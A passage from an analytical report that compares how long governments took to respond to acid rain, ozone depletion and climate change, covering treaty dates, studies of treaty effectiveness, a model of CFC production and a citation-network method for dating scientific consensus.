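Isaksen attributes the early gap to the convention of 1979 and to governments preparing for a limit they expected. Governments that knew of the 1980 baseline had a reason to start early, since cuts made before the protocol existed would count towards the 30%. Isaksen acknowledges another possible explanation, that countries whose emissions were already falling were more inclined to ratify. Both explanations predict a gap that opens before 1985, so the emission figures alone cannot distinguish them.

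The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Ringquist and Kostadinova found that the protocol had no discernible effect, and Isaksen found the same when counting from the protocol's legal start. They differ over whether the cuts of the early 1980s count as part of the treaty process. A similar dispute surrounds the Montreal Protocol and the fall in CFCs.

### Lead times for sulphur dioxide

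The table gives lead times for sulphur dioxide under each standard. Lead times counted from the first hypothesis are ranges because the hypothesis took shape over the 1960s. The consensus date is 1977, the end of the period in which studies confirmed the link.

| Standard | Event | Years from the hypothesis (1960s) | Years from the consensus (1977) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | Framework treaty agreed, 1979 | 10–19 | 2 |
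| Formal | Binding limit opens for signature, 1985 | 16–25 | 8 |
| Formal | Binding limit enters into force, 1987 | 18–27 | 10 |
| Behavioural | Ratifiers' emissions fall sharply, from 1980 | 11–20 | 3 |
| Counterfactual, if the early cuts count | Gap opens, 1980–1985 | 11–25 | 3–8 |
| Counterfactual, if they do not | No added effect found by 1994 | At least 25 | At least 17 |

Here behaviour changed before the binding limit, so dating the response by treaty limits makes it look five to seven years slower than dating it by emissions. Counting from the first sightings of damage in the 1920s would add roughly another forty years to every row.

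The last row is a censored lead time for this protocol only. Emissions did fall, possibly because of national laws, a switch to cleaner fuel or changes in industry, each of which would have its own date. A study that finds no effect from one treaty does not show which other action, if any, was effective.

For nitrogen oxides, which also cause acid rain, the standards differ in the opposite direction. The Sofia Protocol of 1988 required countries to bring these emissions back to their 1987 level by the end of 1994. On average, ratifiers' emissions in 1994 were the same as in 1987, so the behavioural standard gives no date. But Isaksen estimated that emissions would otherwise have risen by 20%. An action that only prevents a rise can still be effective, but an outcome date would miss it. This matters most for hazards that are still growing when governments first act.

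### What pooled studies of treaties find

The best-known attempt to measure the effects of treaties in general is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022). The researchers screened 24,096 records from eleven databases and found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effect. They pooled the 82 better ones, which covered 53 treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime matters, security, and trade and finance. Only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. For the other five kinds, the pooled studies showed no significant effect in the intended direction.

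Some treaties may have done harm, even though signing them counts as a success by the formal standard. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman single out the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, which was associated with worse human rights practices and more child labour in the pooled studies. They suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic credit, knowing they will face few consequences if they break them.

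To combine such different outcomes, the team converted every result into a Z-statistic, which is an estimated effect divided by its margin of uncertainty. This puts emissions and child labour on one scale, but it measures how clearly an effect differs from zero, not how large it is. A small effect in a large dataset can score higher than a large effect in a small one. The pooled result also averages over treaties that vary widely in ambition. It gives good reason to doubt that a typical environmental treaty achieves much, but it can't show what any one treaty did.

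The team also compared four design features of treaties outside trade and finance: complaint procedures, oversight, transparency and enforcement. Only enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion from a treaty body, was associated with better results. Mathieu Poirier, a member of the team, adds in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that trade and finance treaties worked with or without enforcement. Treaties negotiated by a small group of countries also did better than those with hundreds of signatories.

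Neither pattern proves that the design caused the result. Governments that already intend to comply have little to fear from sanctions, so they may be the ones that accept them. Political scientists call this screening, as opposed to constraining, in which the treaty itself changes what a government does. *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), a reply in an earlier dispute over this point, argues that a treaty can do both. If so, a treaty that screens can still have an effect of its own, but part of the apparent benefit of enforcement may come from which countries agreed to it.

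The most important finding for lead times is that a treaty's measured effect depends on the starting date. Steven Hoffman writes in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that studies measuring from ratification found much smaller effects than studies measuring from signature, and that studies measuring from entry into force found none. His team concluded that treaties work through negotiation and changing norms more than through law. The Helsinki record fits this conclusion but also shows why it is uncertain. If governments cut early because they expect a binding law, the cuts will come before the law takes force even though the law caused them. The cuts will also come first if the countries that sign are the ones already cutting. All three explanations produce large early effects and small late ones.

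Some of the weak results for environmental treaties may therefore come from starting the measurement too late. A study that measures from entry into force treats every earlier cut as part of the baseline. Measuring from an earlier date corrects this, but may credit the treaty with cuts that had other causes.

More recently, Nguyen and colleagues argued that studies of the Kyoto Protocol conflict partly because countries ratified in different years. The usual method can compare late ratifiers with early ones, which the treaty has already affected. Nguyen and colleagues instead estimated what each country's emissions would have been without the treaty, using only observations the treaty had not yet affected. In data on 197 countries from 1990 to 2020, they found that ratifying Kyoto reduced carbon dioxide emissions, but the effect of the Doha Amendment was unclear.

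The result has two weaknesses. The method assumes that countries do little before they ratify, which Isaksen disputes for sulphur. Kyoto's binding targets also applied only to developed nations, so for a country such as Fiji, one of the first to ratify, the study measures the effect of joining the treaty, not of an emissions limit.

Evidence about national policies is more encouraging. OECD's *The effects of climate policies on emissions*, a systematic review, estimates the median effect of a climate policy on emissions at about −5% a year compared with no policy, with wide variation between studies. In a companion analysis, OECD's *What makes climate change mitigation policies work?*, income, oil prices and the rule of law explained little of that variation. The OECD suspects that enforcement and administrative capacity matter more, but it infers this from the variation that the measured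 factors left unexplained. Treaties often work through national policies, so a law that a study of national policy counts separately may be the result of a treaty.

### The defence of framework treaties

On the pooled evidence, a framework treaty should do almost nothing, since it has neither a limit nor any way to enforce one. Its defenders reply that its effects come later, because governments that cannot yet agree on limits can agree to measure the problem and keep meeting, which then makes limits possible. The World Health Organization's tobacco treaty followed this model. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health* describes how governments added a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, which entered into force in 2018. The main treaty also helped Uruguay defend a public health measure before a legal tribunal. But the same review warns that treaty negotiations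 are expensive, can fail, and bring any benefits only far in the future.

The air pollution convention is one of the stronger examples of an effective convention. In 1984 its members agreed a protocol requiring each country to help pay for a shared monitoring programme, which collected emission figures, measured the quality of air and rain, and modelled how pollution moved between countries. Members then agreed binding limits on sulphur in 1985, six years after the convention, followed by limits on nitrogen oxides in 1988, volatile organic compounds in 1991 and sulphur again in 1994.

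The 1994 Oslo Protocol is the best evidence that the monitoring mattered. The Helsinki Protocol had set the same 30% cut for every country, which required little data beyond a baseline. At Oslo, negotiators gave each country its own ceiling, based on a model of how emissions affected different ecosystems, which they could hardly have done without shared data. Aakvik and Tjøtta note that Greece, Ireland, Poland and the United Kingdom had stayed out of the Helsinki Protocol but signed at Oslo.

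There is also evidence against the defence. The studies that established the sulphur link were complete by 1977, two years before the convention, and the monitoring protocol entered into force in January 1988, after the Helsinki limit. The shared programme therefore deserves less credit for the first limit than for those that followed. Iceland and Turkey ratified the convention in 1983, but by 2018 neither had ratified any of its protocols on sulphur, nitrogen oxides or volatile organic compounds. Hoffman and colleagues also found no benefit from oversight and transparency, which are most of what a framework treaty provides. But they measured the effect of the treaty that contains those features, not of later treaties that build on it.

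The defence of framework treaties is hard to refute if its supporters look only at those that led to limits. A fair test would list every framework treaty and record the years from each one to the first binding limit. Treaties with no limit yet would stay in the data as censored observations. The comparison group would be similar hazards for which governments went straight to a limit or signed nothing. If the defence is right, hazards with a framework should get limits sooner, or get stricter ones. The comparison would still be imperfect, because governments may choose a framework when a problem is too contentious for limits, which would make frameworks look slower than they are.

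Researchers could also compare countries. If the framework alone changes behaviour, countries that joined the convention but not the Helsinki Protocol should have cut more than countries that joined neither. Isaksen's checks provide weak evidence of this. The protocol's ratifiers had an average advantage of 28% over countries outside the convention, but 17% over convention members that had not ratified it. However, an estimate less sensitive to extreme cases rose only from 17% to 19% when Isaksen removed the convention members from the comparison group, and the group made up only of convention members was too small for a significance test.

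A third test is whether monitoring under a treaty led to tighter limits. Selin and Selin (2026), in *How to evaluate a global environmental agreement*, studied how the parties to seven treaties, on ozone, persistent organic pollutants, mercury and climate, judge their own agreements. They divide the process into agreeing on goals, choosing indicators, asking whether the treaty caused the changes, and revising the treaty in response. A framework would have to prove its value in the final step. Minutes and negotiating drafts could show whether the parties tightened a limit because of what their monitoring had found, and whether they could have got the same information without the treaty. Researchers would look in the same kinds of records for the effect of any AI agreement that sets no limits.

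Accepting the defence means counting the framework treaty as the effective action, but only once a limit has followed. In 1980 nobody could have known whether the 1979 convention would lead to a limit. By 1985 it had, so the lead time from the sulphur consensus could be either two years, to the convention, or eight, to the limit.

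## How long did the response to ozone depletion take?

The response to ozone depletion took 13 years, measured from the first published hypothesis about the chemicals responsible to the first binding international limit. As with sulphur, governments agreed a framework treaty before the binding limit. Thirteen years is the best single figure for comparing ozone with other hazards, but other defensible dates give anything from a negative lead time to 40 years.

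The ozone layer lies roughly 15 to 30 kilometres above the ground and absorbs harmful ultraviolet radiation from the sun. Most of the damage to it came from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. CFCs are cheap, do not burn and are not poisonous. They are also stable enough to drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. *Production of Chlorofluorocarbons in Anticipation of the Montreal Protocol* (Auffhammer, Morzuch and Stranlund, 2003) puts world production of the two main CFCs at 544 tonnes in 1934 and 812,522 tonnes in 1974.

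### The dates in order

The first warning that people might damage the ozone layer concerned nitrogen oxides, not CFCs. In 1970 the Dutch chemist Paul Crutzen described how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone, and scientists soon began to worry about the exhaust of supersonic aircraft. Morris, in *How the Montreal Protocol Applied The Age-Old Philosophy of the Precautionary Principle*, begins the ozone story with Crutzen's work. But the French atmospheric scientist Gérard Mégie (2006), in *From Stratospheric Ozone to Climate Change*, wrote that the nitrogen threat turned out several years later to be unfounded. Since Crutzen named a different cause, 1970 is a fair starting date only for the general idea that human activity could harm the ozone layer.

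The British scientist James Lovelock measured CFCs in the air over the Atlantic on a voyage to Antarctica and back in 1971 and 1972. He reported in *Nature* in 1973 that they posed no conceivable hazard. His measurements mattered to the later warning because they showed that CFCs were spreading through the atmosphere, but they did not identify a harm, so 1973 is not a warning date.

In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, proposed that CFCs could destroy stratospheric ozone. That December they called for a ban on CFCs as propellants in products such as hairspray and deodorant, arguing that it was better to be safe than sorry. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), a UN agency, issued its first global statement on the risk in 1975 (WMO, 2025).

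The first actions followed quickly. American consumers began to boycott CFC sprays in 1975. In 1976 American regulators announced a ban on CFCs in nonessential spray cans, which took effect in 1978. This is why Morris dates the ban to 1976 and Auffhammer and colleagues date it to March 1978. Russell Peterson, a White House environmental adviser who had spent 26 years as a chemist at DuPont, a leading CFC maker, argued for the ban by saying that "chemicals are not innocent until proven guilty". Canada, Norway and Sweden adopted similar bans, and in 1980 the European Community capped its CFC production capacity and committed to cutting aerosol use by 30%.

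Progress then slowed. The UN Environment Programme had adopted a plan of action in 1977 and convened a group in 1982 to negotiate a treaty, but by 1985 the group had not agreed on any controls for CFCs. In March 1985, 43 nations met in Vienna and settled for a convention that bound them only to "take appropriate measures". They also agreed to negotiate again for a binding agreement in 1987.

Two months after the Vienna meeting, in May 1985, Joe Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that ozone over Antarctica was disappearing each southern spring. Their paper alarmed the public and politicians, but it did not establish the cause. In 1986 an American expedition of 18 scientists went to Antarctica to find it. In her summary of their results, which Morris quotes, Susan Solomon said only that chemistry involving man-made compounds "probably" played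 an important part.

Industry groups in America and Europe resisted controls until late 1986, saying there was too little evidence. Then a coalition of about 500 American companies that made or used CFCs announced its support for international regulation. Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, and it entered into force in 1989. It required industrial countries to cut CFCs by about half from their 1986 level.

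By late 1988, after the treaty was signed, it was clear that CFCs and related chemicals were destroying the ozone. DuPont had announced that March that it would stop making CFCs. Governments tightened the treaty several times. A 1990 meeting in London set an end date of 2000 for CFCs in developed countries, and a 1992 meeting in Copenhagen moved it up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010.

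### Thirty-six lead times

The table gives the number of years from each of four warnings to each of nine events. The row for 2000 uses an outcome date, because chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around then.

| Action or outcome | From 1970, nitrogen oxide hypothesis | From 1974, CFC hypothesis | From 1985, ozone hole reported | From 1988, cause settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American consumer boycott, 1975 | 5 | 1 | −10 | −13 |
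| American aerosol ban takes effect, 1978 | 8 | 4 | −7 | −10 |
| Vienna Convention, 1985 | 15 | 11 | 0 | −3 |
| Montreal Protocol adopted, 1987 | 17 | 13 | 2 | −1 |
| Montreal Protocol in force, 1989 | 19 | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Copenhagen meeting brings the end date forward, 1992 | 22 | 18 | 7 | 4 |
| Developed countries end CFC production, 1996 | 26 | 22 | 11 | 8 |
| Chlorine over Antarctica peaks, about 2000 | 30 | 26 | 15 | 12 |
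| Developing countries end CFC production, 2010 | 40 | 36 | 25 | 22 |

Estimates of the lead time range from −13 to 40 years, a spread of 53 years. The possible warning dates span 18 years and the possible action dates span 35, so for ozone the choice of action matters almost twice as much as the choice of warning. Leaving out Crutzen's hypothesis, because it concerned another cause, reduces the spread only to 49 years.

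The podcast's hopeful version of the story uses the 2 in the fourth row, but the order of events in 1985 makes that version hard to accept. The Vienna delegates, working from an eleven-year-old hypothesis, had set 1987 as the date for a binding agreement before the paper on the hole appeared. (The 0 for Vienna is more precisely about minus two months.) The hole may still have changed what the negotiators were willing to sign in 1987, because setting a date for talks does not guarantee a result and the talks that began in 1982 had already failed once. But the hole alone cannot explain why governments were ready to negotiate so soon.

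The −7 for the American ban means that regulators acted on a theory seven years before anyone reported the hole. The ban covered only nonessential sprays in one country, although Mégie estimates that sprays then accounted for almost half of American CFC production. The four years from 1974 to this ban are a good measure of how soon a government can act on a hypothesis. For the world as a whole, the 13 years to the Montreal Protocol or the 22 to the end of production in developed countries are better measures.

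The date of the harm is also uncertain. The usual date, 1985, is when scientists published the discovery of the ozone hole. Mégie links the start of severe losses over Antarctica to stratospheric chlorine reaching about 2 parts per billion, which happened in 1980. Using 1980 instead of 1985 puts the Montreal Protocol seven years after the harm rather than two, and shortens the time between the CFC hypothesis and the harm from eleven years to six.

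### An early response and a late one

Morris, writing for the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, a think tank in Washington and Paris, presents the Montreal Protocol as an early response, in which governments began to phase out the chemicals "long before the science was certain". The institute took advice from a former head of the treaty's secretariat and from the lawyer whose petition had pushed American regulators to act. Both had reason to think well of it, but the dates support Morris's main point, since negotiators signed the treaty a year before scientists had settled the cause (the −1 in the last column of the table).

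The phrase "immediate global response" also appears in the subtitle of *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment* (2021), where it describes a hypothetical response. The study modelled a world that stopped using ozone-depleting substances straight after the warnings of 1974 and 1975, with chemicals and technology already available in the mid-1970s. In this scenario, ozone loss would have been smaller, the hole less extensive and the recovery earlier. The study therefore estimates the damage caused by the delay in the real response.

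Mégie gives the fullest case that the response was late, based on how slowly the atmosphere removes chlorine. The stratosphere could absorb about 200,000 tonnes of chlorine a year from CFCs without exceeding the critical 2 parts per billion. By the time of the Montreal Protocol, production was about 1 million tonnes a year, five times as much. At that rate, each further year of production adds five years to the atmosphere's recovery, so Mégie concluded that "a 50-year atmospheric imbalance has resulted from 10 years of indecision". The treaty's 50% cut would have left production at more than twice the sustainable level, so chlorine would have kept rising, though more slowly. Mégie called the treaty "half a solution" and credited Copenhagen, 18 years after the hypothesis, with stopping production.

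Mégie also described a hypothetical earlier response. In 1978, governments would have halved world production of these chemicals, from 800,000 tonnes a year to 400,000. They would have halved it again about a decade later, once measurements confirmed some ozone loss high in the stratosphere. Chlorine would then have settled at about 1.9 parts per billion in the early 1990s, just under the critical level, and industry could have kept using small amounts of CFCs for essential purposes indefinitely.

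In an economic model, replacing the chemicals under the actual treaty cost about $256 billion between 1975 and 2075, in 1997 dollars. The earlier response would have cost about 13% more with future costs discounted at 5% a year, and about 3% more at 2%. It would have cost about $2 billion a year more in the first two decades and saved about $1 billion a year after 2010. These figures leave out the value of avoiding the ozone hole. Changing the discount rate by two points changes the total by about 80%. The comparison between the two scenarios is more reliable than either total.

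Mégie's claim that the earlier response would have avoided the hole completely is harder to accept. The same article dates the crossing of 2 parts per billion to 1980 in reality and 1988 in the imagined scenario. But it also says that measures taken in 1978 could not have affected the stratosphere before the mid-1980s, because CFCs take years to leak out of products and several more to rise. These claims cannot both be right. If the delay is as long as Mégie says, nothing governments did after the 1974 warning could have prevented the first severe losses. Acting sooner would only have made the hole smaller and closed it earlier, which is all the 2021 study claimed.

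Morris and Mégie hardly disagree about what happened, but they use different dates. Morris measures from proof to the first binding limit, while Mégie measures from the hypothesis to the point when production fell to a level the atmosphere could absorb. Whether the response was quick therefore depends on how much proof governments should have required. In 1981 Alan Miller, an environmental lawyer who later advised on Morris's paper, told US senators that they would have to make rules despite scientific uncertainty and that waiting ten years would be costly. Negotiators in 1985 had the same theory as negotiators in 1975, with better evidence that it was plausible. That supports Mégie's complaint about the years in between, but it does not show that governments could have agreed on a treaty in 1975, because the industry was still opposed and substitutes were not yet on the market for every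 use.

### What happened to CFC production

The production record does not fit either account neatly. According to Auffhammer and colleagues, whose figures come from Western and Japanese manufacturers and their subsidiaries, output of the two main CFCs fell by an average of 3.54% a year from 1974 to the end of 1982, then grew by an average of 6.15% a year from 1983 to 1987. Compounding those rates gives about 610,000 tonnes in 1982 and about 820,000 in 1987. Thirteen years after Molina and Rowland published, the manufacturers were making roughly as much as in 1974.

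The behavioural standard gives two answers. The first fall came within about a year of the hypothesis, the fastest positive lead time in the record. The boycott and the national bans are the obvious explanation, although the fall began before any ban took effect. The lasting fall began only after the Montreal Protocol. Anyone who had dated the outcome in 1982 would have called the response a quick success and had to withdraw the claim five years later. Outcome dates need to be checked against later years, because an early fall may be only a pause.

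A possible reason for the rise is the treaty itself. Environmental agreements usually set cuts as a percentage of what a country produced in some baseline year. If producers expect such an agreement but do not yet know the baseline, they can gain by producing more now, because a higher baseline allows them more later. Auffhammer and colleagues tested for this with a model in which two players, the United States and the rest of the world, each choose their output in response to the other's. The equation for the United States is

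U = β₀ + β₁R + β₂R₇₅₋₈₂ + β₃R₈₃₋₈₇ + β₄P + β₅G + ε,

where U is American output in a given year, R is output in the rest of the world, P is the price of oil (a stand-in for production costs), G is American GDP (a stand-in for demand) and ε is the error. The terms R₇₅₋₈₂ and R₈₃₋₈₇ equal R in those years and zero otherwise, so β₃ measures how much more strongly American producers matched foreign output once negotiations were under way. A second equation does the same for the rest of the world.

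The two sides behaved differently, and the net result was more CFC production worldwide than there would otherwise have been. If this is right, the prospect of the treaty made the problem worse for some years before the treaty improved it. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there are only five yearly figures from the negotiation period and the rest of the world, mostly European and Japanese companies, is treated as one player. A new use for CFCs, or a change in demand that GDP does not capture, could produce the same pattern. The study was not presented as a formal test of the theory.

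Whether an expected treaty speeds up action or delays it may depend on whether its baseline year has already passed. When governments negotiated the limit in the Helsinki Protocol on sulphur, the baseline year was already over, which rewarded early cuts. The Montreal Protocol's baseline year, 1986, was still ahead when negotiations started, so producers had a reason to delay cuts.

### Did the treaty cause the cuts?

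Economists were the first to doubt the treaty's effect. Protecting the ozone layer is a public good, since every country benefits whether or not it contributes. Economic theory predicts that each country acting alone will still cut its emissions a little, until a further cut would cost it more than it gains. Richer countries should cut more, because they have more to spend and tend to value protection more. In *The voluntary provision of a pure public good*, Murdoch and Sandler (1997) found that the cuts countries made before the treaty's limits applied rose almost linearly with national income. The first targets were therefore consistent with what countries would have done without the treaty.

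If so, the Montreal Protocol formalized a change already in progress, and the counterfactual lead time for the first limit is undefined because the limit made no difference. The pattern is weak evidence of that, though, because the treaty gave developing countries about a decade longer to comply. Richer countries would therefore also have cut first if they were preparing for a limit they expected to bind them.

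Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, questioned the emissions data. Many of the figures were imputed (estimated to fill gaps), and they showed larger cuts than the countries had reported to the UN Environment Programme. The imputation method also appeared to create a link between income and cuts that was not in the real emissions. When Wagner repeated the analysis with the UN figures, the straight-line relationship no longer held.

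Murdoch and Sandler (2009) defended their work in a reply, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*. They argued that governments in the late 1980s could respond only to the information they had, which was the World Resources Institute dataset in question. They added that the UN figures were also flawed because they could include stocks, and that large producers probably built up reserves of CFCs before switching their factories to substitutes, which would distort the measured size of their cuts.

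The first point helps with the question of what governments believed when they chose their targets, but not with whether emissions fell, which is what lead times depend on. The production record also fits poorly with the 1997 result, since a rise of 6% a year up to 1987 leaves little room for large cuts before the treaty was signed, except in particular countries. The point about stockpiles is fair, and it applies to any study that infers emissions from production or sales. On balance, Wagner has the stronger argument about the straight line, but a failed correlation does not establish that the treaty caused the cuts.

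Several other studies have modelled a "world avoided", the atmosphere as it would have been without the Montreal Protocol, and concluded that ozone would have been severely depleted over the whole planet by the middle of this century. The result depends on how much CFC the world is assumed to have produced without a treaty, and unchecked growth gives a much worse future than the modest voluntary cuts that Murdoch and Sandler had in mind. But their argument concerned only the first targets. Mégie calculated that those targets would only have slowed the rise in chlorine, so most of the benefit must have come from the later decisions to end production. Nobody has shown that countries would have gone that far on their own. If countries accepted the first limit mostly out of self-interest but not the later ones, the treaty became effective in the counterfactual sense in the 1990s, and the lead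 time from the hypothesis is at least 16 years and closer to 22.

### When the ozone layer will recover

The latest date that could count as the action is the recovery of the ozone layer, which has not happened. According to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, a UN scientific panel estimated in 2022 that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 in the rest of the world if current policies stayed in place. Those dates give lead times of 92, 71 and 66 years from the CFC hypothesis.

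The executive summary of the next assessment is available in NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and the full report is due at the end of the year. The expected recovery date for the Antarctic ozone hole may now be later. Cassella (2026) reported in December, in *NASA Confirms*, that the hole could recover by the 2070s if countries keep enforcing the treaty, and NOAA (2026) says only "later this century".

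One reason for a delay is that the Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstock, the raw material for making other chemicals. Negotiators expected only about 0.5% of it to escape and production to decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) put the leakage at about 3.6%, and reported use of these feedstocks rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. If that continues, it could delay recovery in the middle latitudes by 7 years (range 6 to 11). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) gives the delayed date as about 2073, but adding 7 years to the 2040 date for most of the world gives 2047. The two figures probably use different definitions of recovery, such as the level of chlorine and the level of ozone. The University of Maryland's *High Emissions from Feedstocks and Aged Equipment are Delaying Ozone Recovery* describes a 17-year gap between projections and points to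 emissions from old equipment as well as from feedstocks.

The ozone hole varies too much from year to year for a single year's size to date the recovery. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since satellite monitoring began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, attributes the size of the 2026 hole mainly to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Chlorine is a steadier measure of recovery. In the roughly quarter of a century since its peak around 2000, the amount of chlorine from ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica has fallen about a third of the way back to its level before the hole appeared.

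## How long has the response to climate change taken?

The response to climate change took 96 years, counting from the first calculation that burning coal could warm the planet to the first climate treaty. It took 4 years if the count starts in the summer when climate change became front-page news. If the response ends only when global emissions begin to fall permanently, it has lasted at least 130 years so far, counting from the first calculation. Unlike the estimate for ozone, the estimate for climate depends more on the choice of warning than on the choice of action, because scientists took about a century to understand the hazard.

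### Arrhenius and the missing harm

The physics is older than any warning. As Grassl and Metz recount in *Climate change*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume, Joseph Fourier compared the atmosphere in 1824 to a glass plate over an insulated box. In 1863 John Tyndall described how the air lets the sun's heat in more easily than it lets the Earth's heat out. Neither was writing about human activity. Then in 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius argued that burning more coal could raise temperatures at the Earth's surface. The rule Arrhenius found still holds, and in modern form it is

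ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀),

where ΔT is the eventual warming, C₀ and C are the concentrations of carbon dioxide before and after, and S is the warming from a doubling. Grassl and Metz put Arrhenius's estimate of S at 3–5 °C. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, gave 2.0–4.5 °C.

The chapter's opening summary dates the first scientifically credible early warning to 1897, a year after the paper. The chapter's history of the 1890s mentions no document from 1897, so 1896 is the safer date.

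It is harder to say whether the paper was a warning. Arrhenius named a cause and a mechanism but no harm. He worried about what a colder climate would do to Scandinavia, and the prospect of a warmer one did not alarm him. Guy Stewart Callendar, a British engineer, went further in 1938 and connected a measured rise in carbon dioxide with a measured rise in temperature since 1900. But he expected the warming to do good, by helping farmers in the north and delaying the return of the glaciers.

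Few scientists took up Callendar's argument. Other meteorologists did not believe carbon dioxide was rising, and they had some reason, since Callendar could only place the level around 1900 between 274 and 292 parts per million. Most also knew little about how heat radiation passes through the air. Charles David Keeling settled whether carbon dioxide was rising with stations on Hawaii and in Antarctica that began measuring in 1957 and 1958. By 1970 their records showed an increase of about 0.4% a year. Scientists disagreed for longer about the size of the warming. Published estimates of S went from 2.5 °C in 1956 to under 2 °C in 1960, when a researcher allowed for clouds, and to nearly 10 °C in 1963, when another allowed for water vapour.

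In 1965 a panel of scientists advising President Lyndon Johnson warned that the changes in climate "could be deleterious from the point of view of human beings", and listed melting ice and rising seas among the possible effects. Other scientists had voiced similar worries since the late 1950s, so historians could defend a date a few years earlier. But 1965 is a much better match than 1896 for the ozone hypothesis of 1974, which also named a harm from the start. Counting from 1896 shows how long people have had the means to work out that coal would warm the planet.

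### Dating a consensus from citations

Experts asked to date their field's agreement from memory will give different years. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation*, the sociologists Shwed and Bearman (2010) looked for a way to date agreement from the references in scientific papers, without asking any expert to judge the science. Scientists mostly cite work they agree with, so a divided field should form camps that cite their own members, and the camps should merge as the question is settled.

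The method has six steps, which adams and Light (2015) set out in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* when they applied it to a question before the US Supreme Court:

1. Pick a question and search a database for papers about it. For sunlight and skin cancer, Shwed and Bearman combined words such as "solar" and "tanning" with words such as "melanoma".
2. Link every paper to the papers it cites.
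3. Cut the network into overlapping periods. The length of each period depends on how old the references in the papers typically are.
4. Have a program sort the papers of each period into groups that mostly cite one another, and calculate how sharply the groups are divided. The score is called modularity.
5. Divide the score by the logarithm of the number of papers, because modularity depends on the size of the network.
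6. Follow the score over time. A fall to a low level that lasts is the sign of consensus.

Modularity compares the citations inside each group with the number that chance would put there:

Q = (e₁ − a₁²) + (e₂ − a₂²) + …

Here e₁ is the share of all citations that link two papers in group 1. Each citation has two ends, the citing paper and the cited paper, and a₁ is the share of all these ends that belong to group 1. Suppose a field has two equal groups and 100 citations. If 45 citations are within each group and 10 are between them, Q is 2 × (0.45 − 0.25) = 0.40. If 30 are within each group and 40 are between them, Q is 0.10. After the adjustment for size, a score of 0.40 counts half as much in a network of 10,000 papers as in one of 100, because the logarithm of 10,000 is twice the logarithm of 100.

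The split in the scientific literature on climate change closed quickly. According to The Conversation's *Exxon climate revelations are just part of a long history*, researchers settled the main question of human causation in the early 1990s, then turned to narrower problems such as the behaviour of clouds. Shwed and Bearman call this path a spiral. Research on smoking followed a cycle instead. Evidence that smoking caused cancer emerged in the 1950s, but the divisions in the literature shrank and grew again for decades.

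By adams and Light's account, the US Surgeon General's first report on smoking, in 1964, came out before the split in the literature had closed. For climate, the IPCC's 1995 report came just after the score's steepest fall, and its 2007 report came long after the score had settled. A lead time counted from the official statement would therefore start early for smoking and late for climate.

The estimated date of consensus also depends on which papers go into the network. Adams and Light analysed their full set of more than 19,000 papers, as well as smaller sets built outwards from the works that professional bodies had cited in the dispute. Consensus seemed to arrive later in the sets that stayed closer to those works, although the curves were nearly the same from the late 1990s on.

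### Objections to the method

The sociologists Bruggeman, Traag and Uitermark (2012), in *Detecting communities through network data*, objected that Shwed and Bearman had treated every citation as support, although some citations are critical. They extended the method to count critical citations as negative links, and found that a small proportion of such links, of a size common in science, was enough to change the groups significantly. They also doubted that papers which don't cite each other must disagree, and argued that the groups found without negative links are specialised subfields rather than rival camps.

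Shwed and Bearman (2012) replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* that their critics had misunderstood the purpose of the groups. They also argued that the proposed repair would defeat the method's purpose, because an expert would have to decide which citations are hostile, and the method was meant to avoid relying on experts' opinions of the dispute.

The reply is a fair criticism of the repair, but hostile citations are still a problem. We know how common they are only for parts of the literature. Lamers, Boyack and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating disagreement in the scientific literature*, cite a study of more than 750,000 references in papers from an immunology journal, which classed about 2% as negative. They measured disagreement by searching about four million papers for phrases such as "contrary to previous studies", and they published the search terms so that others could check them.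 This avoids much of the trouble with expert coding. But the papers date from 2000 to 2015, so the results cannot show when climate scientists came to agree.

The point about subfields is more damaging, and research on HIV and AIDS supports it. *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields* tracked modularity in two journals from 1988 to 2008 and found that it generally rose. Growing fields divide into specialities, so it would be odd to read this rise as growing disagreement among scientists about AIDS. Modularity also dropped sharply in the late 1990s, just after the journals began to label their articles by discipline.

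The smoking result has the same ambiguity. The project's summary on Grantome, a site that lists research grants, traces the strong divisions of the 1970s to scientists working on a safer cigarette. They would have had little reason to do that work unless they thought ordinary cigarettes were dangerous, so the divisions may reflect a separate line of research as much as any doubt about cancer. The Conversation attributes the divisions of that period to biased studies that tobacco companies paid for, and both explanations could be true.

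The climate curve could have fallen for a reason other than agreement. The IPCC, founded in 1988, gave oceanographers, meteorologists and modellers a common set of reports to cite, and that alone might have pulled their literatures together. The best check is to read the papers. Mashey (2007), in *history of agw consensus*, describes how the historian Naomi Oreskes examined abstracts from 1993 to 2003, expecting to see the consensus form, and found that it was already there. The Conversation reports that a separate analysis of papers from 1991 to 2011 also found strong agreement from the first years. These studies show that the consensus existed by 1991 or 1993, but they cannot show when it began because they cover no earlier papers.

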